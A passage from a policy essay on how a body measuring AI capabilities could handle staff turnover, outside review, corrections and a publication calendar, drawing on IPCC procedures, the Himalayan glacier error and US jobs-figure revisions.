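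Ordinary American federal pay scales stop a little below $200,000, far less than a leading AI company would offer an experienced researcher. If each employee costs $250,000 including overheads, CAISI's annual budget of $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The centre can borrow specialists from other agencies and national laboratories, but they may return to their old jobs before the next round of testing.

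Neither institute regularly publishes its staff turnover rate, which would be useful to outsiders. If 20% of a team leave each year, about half the original members remain after three years (0.8³). If 40% leave, only about a fifth remain (0.6³), and the team may struggle to explain why this year's result differs from one it published three years ago. A body in that position needs at least two people who can run every test, complete records of prompts and software settings, and an overlap of a few months when someone leaves. During the overlap, the new tester could start by repeating an old evaluation from the records alone. If the result does not match, the records are missing something, and the previous tester is still there to help fill the gap.

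### Fresh knowledge, memory and industry ties

New people matter most where the subject is changing fastest. A rater who last worked closely with AI two years ago may not know what current agents can do, and may also be attached to an old opinion. But the OECD's experience shows that a series can lose a lot when most of its raters are new or understand the task differently. Replacing a third of the raters each round is a reasonable compromise if the rest return. Replacing about half of the report's authors seems right, since they can explain a change of view in the text. Technical staff should stay as long as they are good at the work, because memory is most valuable in the people who run the tests. They also need fresh opinions less if outsiders regularly review their methods.

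It is harder to decide whether to include experts from AI companies. They often know things that nobody else does, and a panel without them can be badly out of date. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic difference between the forecasts of industry professionals and those of computer scientists, economists or policy specialists, although the leaders of AI companies expected much faster progress than the median expert did. But a forecast about AI in general does not affect the price of one company's product, so the finding is little evidence that employees would be impartial when rating their employer's model or a rival's.

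The IPCC allows company employees to help write its reports. Its 2018 report on global warming of 1.5°C had lead authors from ExxonMobil and Saudi Aramco, who worked in large teams on text that outsiders reviewed. Company employees could help write an AI report in the same way if the institution published everyone's interests and no chapter depended on company staff. Rating is different because raters produce only a number, with no text for colleagues to challenge. It is safer for company experts to submit evidence and answer the raters' questions, then leave before the raters give their scores.

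## Reviewing, timing and correcting published findings

Good experts can still publish false findings, or publish true ones too late to be useful. A measuring body therefore needs outside reviewers for its drafts, a publication calendar and a procedure for correcting mistakes. The IPCC reviews its reports more thoroughly than almost any other scientific body, yet in 2007 it published an error about glaciers that a careful reader could have spotted without knowing the subject.

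### The IPCC's procedure

An IPCC report begins with a scoping meeting, at which scientists and government representatives draft an outline. The member governments, who together form the Panel, then decide whether to commission the report and agree on its scope, schedule and budget. According to IPCC (2013), the authors then write a first draft and send it to expert reviewers, who normally have eight weeks to comment and should have at least six. The authors revise it, and the second draft goes to governments as well as experts for at least eight more weeks.

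Any scientist who declares relevant expertise can register to review an IPCC report, so the comments can run into the tens of thousands. Reviewers made about 37,000 comments on the 2007 report about the impacts of climate change, according to the InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010).

Two to four review editors oversee each chapter of an IPCC report. They may not write or review that chapter, and they must ensure that the authors consider the reviewers' comments and describe any real disagreements. The InterAcademy Council pointed out that these editors are not truly independent, because the scientists in charge of the report choose them. When the report is finished, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.

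Governments then "accept" the full report, which can run to thousands of pages, without discussing each line. They "approve" its summary for policymakers line by line, and the summary must be consistent with the full report.

### What government approval gains and costs

An approval session usually takes a week. In *Governmental Approval*, De Pryck and Hulme (2022) describe delegates working through the draft while its authors answer objections from a podium. A sentence passes when nobody asks to speak against it. Delegates can hardly rewrite a sentence without the authors' consent, but they can agree to delete it. In 2014 they nearly cut a paragraph on climate justice, and became more cooperative only when the authors threatened to resign.

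The main benefit of approval is that governments find it awkward to dispute a sentence they have approved, but they can still distance themselves from the findings. After approving the 2018 summary on global warming of 1.5°C, the United States had the minutes record that approving it did not mean endorsing all the findings. It later joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report at a climate summit.

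*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared the drafts and final versions of eight summaries. All eight grew, by 17% to 53%. The paper also traced 886 changes in one summary. The summary's writers made about two-thirds of these before the approval session, after reading governments' written comments, most often to make the text clearer or more rigorous. Changes during the session more often concerned policy relevance or added examples. Mach and several colleagues had helped run the report and judged the purpose of each change themselves, so their classification may be generous, though the count of changes is harder to bias.

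If written comments produce most of the improvements, a measuring body can ask governments for comments without giving them a vote. Governments might put less work into commenting on a text they don't have to approve, but a ministry that expects journalists to ask about a report still has good reason to read the draft.

Approval does the most harm to the most sensitive passages. The 2014 summary on cutting emissions lost three figures that grouped countries by region or income, and its section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. Governments were negotiating the Paris Agreement at the time and could have used this material. Authors may also leave out findings that they expect to be disputed, and counting edits can't detect those omissions.

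Government approval doesn't always weaken a contested finding. In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed a passage on the carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given level. *Changing climate change* recounts that the passage's authors had heard rumours of the opposition and prepared for it. The passage was reportedly the last that governments approved, and Mach and colleagues found that it had grown from 145 words to 275.

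Governments sometimes fail to agree on a summary. In October 2025 they spent five days on the summary of the UN Environment Programme's Global Environment Outlook, which uses a similar procedure, and for the first time failed to approve one. AFP's *Fight over fossil fuels nixes key text of UN environment report* (2025) reports that Saudi Arabia and the United States objected to references to phasing out fossil fuels, while other countries objected to language on gender, conflict and subsidies. The full report of more than 1,200 pages came out without a negotiated summary.

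Line-by-line approval by governments looks like a poor way to review findings on AI capability. China would be unlikely to approve a sentence placing Kimi K3 behind the leading American models at hacking, and the United States might object to one about the safeguards on its own companies' models. Both might accept a statement that AI is improving quickly, which ministers already know.

### Words for confidence and likelihood

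IPCC authors use a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty, called calibrated language. Confidence describes how far readers should trust a finding, on a five-step scale from very low to very high. It depends on the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and on how far the experts and studies agree (low, medium or high). Where the authors can estimate a probability, they also use a likelihood term.

| Term | Probability |
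|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so a finding with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely". Authors should use the narrowest term they can defend.

The two scales measure different things. AISI could say with very high confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into Zero Energy. It could have only low confidence about whether the model can break into most well-defended company networks, and it would be wiser to give no probability for those at all. When AISI's directors told the prime minister that they were "highly uncertain" whether AI would outrun human control, he could have taken that to mean a chance of 10% or 60%, and a likelihood term would have narrowed the range.

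Readers don't always interpret the IPCC's likelihood terms as intended. In experiments by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, people read "very likely" as well below 90%, and came closer to the intended meaning when the numbers appeared beside the words. A measuring body should therefore print the numerical range every time it uses such a term.

Calibrated language also lets a body check its own judgement. If it calls 50 forecasts "likely" and only 20 come true, it has been overconfident. Many forecasts about AI can be checked within a year or two, while climate scientists may have to wait decades.

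### The Himalayan glacier error

The IPCC's 2007 report on impacts said the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high" if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. The next sentence said their area would probably shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year, a loss of only 80%. The real area was about 33,000 square kilometres, a third of what the report said would remain (Yale Climate Connections, 2010). The IPCC cited a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF, which had taken the date from a magazine article.

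The InterAcademy Council could trace how the passage got through review because the IPCC had published the reviewers' comments. Six experts reviewed that section of the first draft, and none criticised it. On the second draft, David Saltz of Ben Gurion University wrote, "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The authors noted that they had missed this point, but did not change the text. Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University doubted the claim for the western Himalaya and cited research suggesting that large glaciers there were growing. The authors replied that they had been unable to obtain her references. The review editors did not insist on a better answer to either comment.

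India's government objected to the "very drastic" conclusion in the draft summary and asked for it to be referenced or deleted. The authors removed the boxed text from the summary, but nobody applied the objection to the chapter, so the error stayed there. Governments had read the summary closely because they had to approve it, whereas they only had to accept the chapter.

The number of comments probably contributed. An author with hundreds to answer can easily give a fatal objection no more attention than a spelling correction. The InterAcademy Council recommended that review editors pick out the most important issues and that authors answer those in detail. This takes little extra work, and a measuring body should do the same. One person could also check every number in a draft against its source, which would have caught the glacier error without a glaciologist's help.

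The IPCC then handled the error badly. Its chair, Rajendra Pachauri, called an Indian government paper that contradicted the claim "voodoo science". The IPCC acknowledged the mistake only in January 2010, nearly three years after publication. The reviewers called its response to the errors "slow and inadequate", according to Earth Equity News' *independent review of ipcc released* (2010). Harold Shapiro, who led the review, said the errors "did dent the credibility of the process", as Inside Climate News' *IPCC Procedures Get Tough Rebuke from Distinguished Panel* reports. The errors did not affect the report's key findings, but much of the public heard only about the glacier error.

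### The correction procedure

The IPCC had no agreed procedure for such a case. IPCC (2010) shows that its Bureau was discussing one by May 2010, before the reviewers reported, and the Panel adopted it a year later. The protocol, as amended in IPCC (2013), covers only mistakes that the authors could have avoided with the information they had. Nobody can use it to reopen a difference of opinion or add later research, and IPCC (2024) repeats this limit.

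Anyone who finds a possible error reports it to the IPCC secretariat, and the scientists now in charge of that subject decide whether to pursue it. If the chapter's original authors agree that it is an error, they write a correction, and the IPCC posts it online. If they disagree, a small group that includes at least one expert from outside the chapter examines the passage. If the dispute continues, it goes to at least three experts who had no part in the original assessment. If there is still no agreement, the IPCC posts a "Contested Erratum", which describes the claimed error and leaves the question to a later assessment.

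The deadlines in a fully disputed case add up to eight months, and several steps have no deadline. That is tolerable for a report that governments will use for six or seven years, but a company might have replaced an AI model by the time a dispute over its score is settled. A measuring body should aim to settle most complaints within a month, and mark a score as "under review" once someone outside the testing team finds the complaint plausible. Without that initial check, companies could get any score they disliked marked this way just by complaining.

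The IPCC does not count a finding as an error just because newer information has made it out of date, and that limit is worth keeping. If the OECD rated AI correctly in November 2024 and a better model appeared in January, the rating would need an update but would not contain a mistake. A body that called every update a correction would look much less reliable than it was.

### AI reports that governments do not approve

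The International AI Safety Report gives its writers the final say. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts of the latest edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A combined draft then went to senior researchers, representatives of industry and civil society, and a panel of experts nominated by governments. The panel gave "technical feedback only", so governments could not delete any text.

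The report came out about a year after the previous edition, a pace the IPCC's procedure does not allow. It lists nominees from 29 countries, including China but not the United States. If the report had needed every major government's approval, American reluctance could have delayed it. Without that approval, the report carries less political weight, and according to its disclaimer, it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

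It handles comments less well. Eighteen companies and other industry organisations reviewed the draft, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The writers considered the feedback and used it "where appropriate", but the report's account of its process includes no commitment to publish the comments or the replies. Publishing them would let readers see whether a company had asked for softer wording and whether the writers had agreed.

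The same team published two short updates after the January 2025 report (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Second key update*, 2025). *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) covered technical safeguards and risk management under the same rule about technical feedback. Limiting an update to one or two subjects lets the writers finish it in months without revising the rest of the report.

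The UN panel worked faster still, publishing its preliminary report at most 21 weeks after its members took up their posts. The IPCC's two formal reviews take at least 14 weeks. If the UN panel had held the same reviews, it would have had about seven weeks to write a draft and revise it twice. The panel therefore can't have had much time for outside review, and was right to call the report preliminary. It has longer to write its next annual report, and could use the extra time to publish a draft and invite comments.

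### How quickly a finding goes out of date

The OECD fixed the ratings for its capability indicators in November 2024 and released them in June 2025, seven months later. If capability doubles every D months and a body publishes L months after it stops collecting evidence, the best AI will have moved on by a factor of:

2^(L/D)

AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months to 4.7 months. Growth over a seven-month delay would be a factor of 1.8 at the slower pace and 2.8 at the faster one.

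These figures are only an illustration, because AISI's doubling times come from hacking tasks. No one has shown that AI's social skills or its ability to handle objects double at that rate, and the OECD's five levels don't double at all. But some of the ratings did become dated quickly. The OECD had put language models at level 1 for problem solving. In July, a month after it released the ratings, leading AI systems achieved gold-medal scores on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad questions. Mathematics is only one kind of problem solving, so this does not prove the rating wrong, but it would have given a minister reading it that summer reason to question it.

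The OECD planned its first update for the beginning of 2026. Early that year it was still asking for evidence, and no updated ratings seem to have appeared by the start of December 2026. The existing ratings were then 25 months old, long enough for a roughly 9-fold increase at the slower doubling time and a roughly 40-fold increase at the faster one. The OECD had also used these ratings in its 2026 measure of how exposed occupations are to AI, so that measure partly reflected AI as it was in 2024.

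Even a report published promptly can become outdated before the next one appears. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. If METR's time horizon for software tasks has kept doubling every 4.2 months, the equivalent figure in December would be about two and a half hours.

Governments can also cause the delay. IPCC member governments control its publication dates, and in October 2026 they failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on a timeline for the next three main reports (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*, 2026). They disagreed over whether the reports should be ready for the Paris Agreement's second global stocktake, a review of progress whose technical phase ends in June 2028. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists four proposed timetables. In all four,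 only the first report would be out before the technical phase ends, and the last would appear between September 2028 and July 2029, depending on the timetable. Supporters of a slower schedule argued that authors who started in 2025 needed reasonable time, and that a political deadline should not dictate the pace of the science.

The workload argument is fair, but it would be easier to settle if scientists, not governments, had the final say. On 4 December, Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported that governments had agreed on a 2027 budget and put off talks on the timeline again.

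### Revising the US jobs figures

Economic statisticians publish early and revise on a schedule. Each month, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics asks about 121,000 employers how many people are on their payrolls. It publishes a first estimate early the next month, before many employers have replied, and revises it in each of the following two months as more replies arrive. Once a year, the bureau also makes a "benchmark revision", adjusting the series to match unemployment insurance tax records, which cover nearly all jobs.

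On 1 August 2025 the bureau cut its estimate of May job growth from 144,000 to 19,000 and of June job growth from 147,000 to 14,000. In September it announced a preliminary benchmark revision of minus 911,000 jobs for the year to March, which removed about half of the growth it had reported. The final revision, published in February 2026, was slightly smaller.

These revisions are tiny as a share of all jobs. The 258,000 jobs that the bureau removed in August were less than 0.2% of the country's total of about 159 million. But the headline figure is the monthly change, a small difference between two very large totals, so a small percentage error in either total can be as large as the change itself. Few news reports mentioned that the bureau's margin of error for the monthly change was more than 100,000 jobs in either direction.

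President Trump, who dismissed the commissioner over the August figures, also claimed that the bureau had inflated job figures before the 2024 election and removed the jobs afterwards. But the bureau had announced a preliminary downward revision of 818,000 jobs in August 2024, eleven weeks before the vote.

Announcing revisions in advance did not prevent the accusation, partly because most people hear the first figure on the news and never learn that it is provisional. Revisions often go in the same direction for several months, especially when the economy is turning, so a run of cuts can look deliberate to someone who expects honest errors to cancel out. The public also can't see the late replies that caused the revisions, because the law keeps them confidential.

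AI results would probably have a worse problem, because testers usually find better prompts and tools over time, so most revisions would raise the models' scores. A company could accuse the body of exaggerating danger, or a minister could accuse it of having hidden it earlier. The body should publish its revision record beside each provisional figure. For example, a bulletin could give a time horizon of two hours and add that final figures have averaged 25% higher than provisional ones. If the revisions are that predictable, the body should also adjust its first estimate for them, so that later changes are as likely to go down as up.

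### A workable calendar

No single publication can be both quick and thoroughly reviewed, so a measuring body needs at least two. Published figures are oldest just before the next edition comes out, when their age equals the publication delay plus the interval between editions. The figures in an annual report that takes five months to write, review and revise can therefore be up to 17 months old. If measured capability doubles every 4.7 months, the best models would by then be at about 12 times the published figure. With a quarterly bulletin that appears one month after testing ends, they would be at no more than 1.8 times the published figure.

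| Publication | Timing | Checks before release | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional bulletin | Every quarter, on dates announced a year ahead | A second internal team and one outside reviewer | New scores, margins of error and past revisions |
| Reviewed report | Every year | Six weeks of outside review, with comments and replies published afterwards | Final scores, trends, methods and confidence levels |
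| Revision log | On the day of each change | Approval by someone outside the testing team | Old figure, new figure and reason |
| Unscheduled release | Within two weeks of a result that meets a published criterion | The same as for a bulletin | The result and the criterion it met |

The bulletin should contain little besides measurements, because a few people can check a table in two weeks but not a long argument about what it means. The annual report can take longer because explanations of methods and risks go out of date more slowly than scores. Governments should have the same six weeks to review it as other reviewers, and no power to veto it. The report should print the latest bulletin's figures at the front, so that a minister who reads only the first page doesn't rely on old ones.

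Each entry in the revision log should give one of four reasons for the change: more data, a better method, a mistake, or new information about the model. It should also disclose whether a company or official asked for the change. Old versions have to stay online so that readers can check the log. The IPCC posts its corrections but tracks open cases on a protected website, so outsiders can't see how many complaints are waiting or for how long. An AI body could publish the number and age of its open cases without revealing anything secret.

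Unscheduled releases need criteria that the body sets in advance, or people will suspect politics whenever one appears. Three seem sufficient:

- a model solves a test that no model had solved, or at least doubles the best time horizon in the last bulletin
- a new estimate of the trend falls outside the range the body last published
- a correction changes a headline figure by more than its margin of error.

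A second team should confirm the result before release, since a single lucky run could otherwise cause a false alarm. The head of the institution should decide whether a result meets a criterion. AISI's Zero Energy results would have met the first criterion. Its February estimate of 4.7 months would probably have met the second, and the public would have seen it in early spring instead of May.

The criteria would also show when quarterly publication is too slow. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the best horizon grows by about 56% in a quarter, so a doubling since the last bulletin would be unusual. At the pace AISI measured in the summer of 2026, a doubling would happen every quarter. If a body has to make unscheduled releases two quarters in a row, it should start publishing the bulletin monthly.
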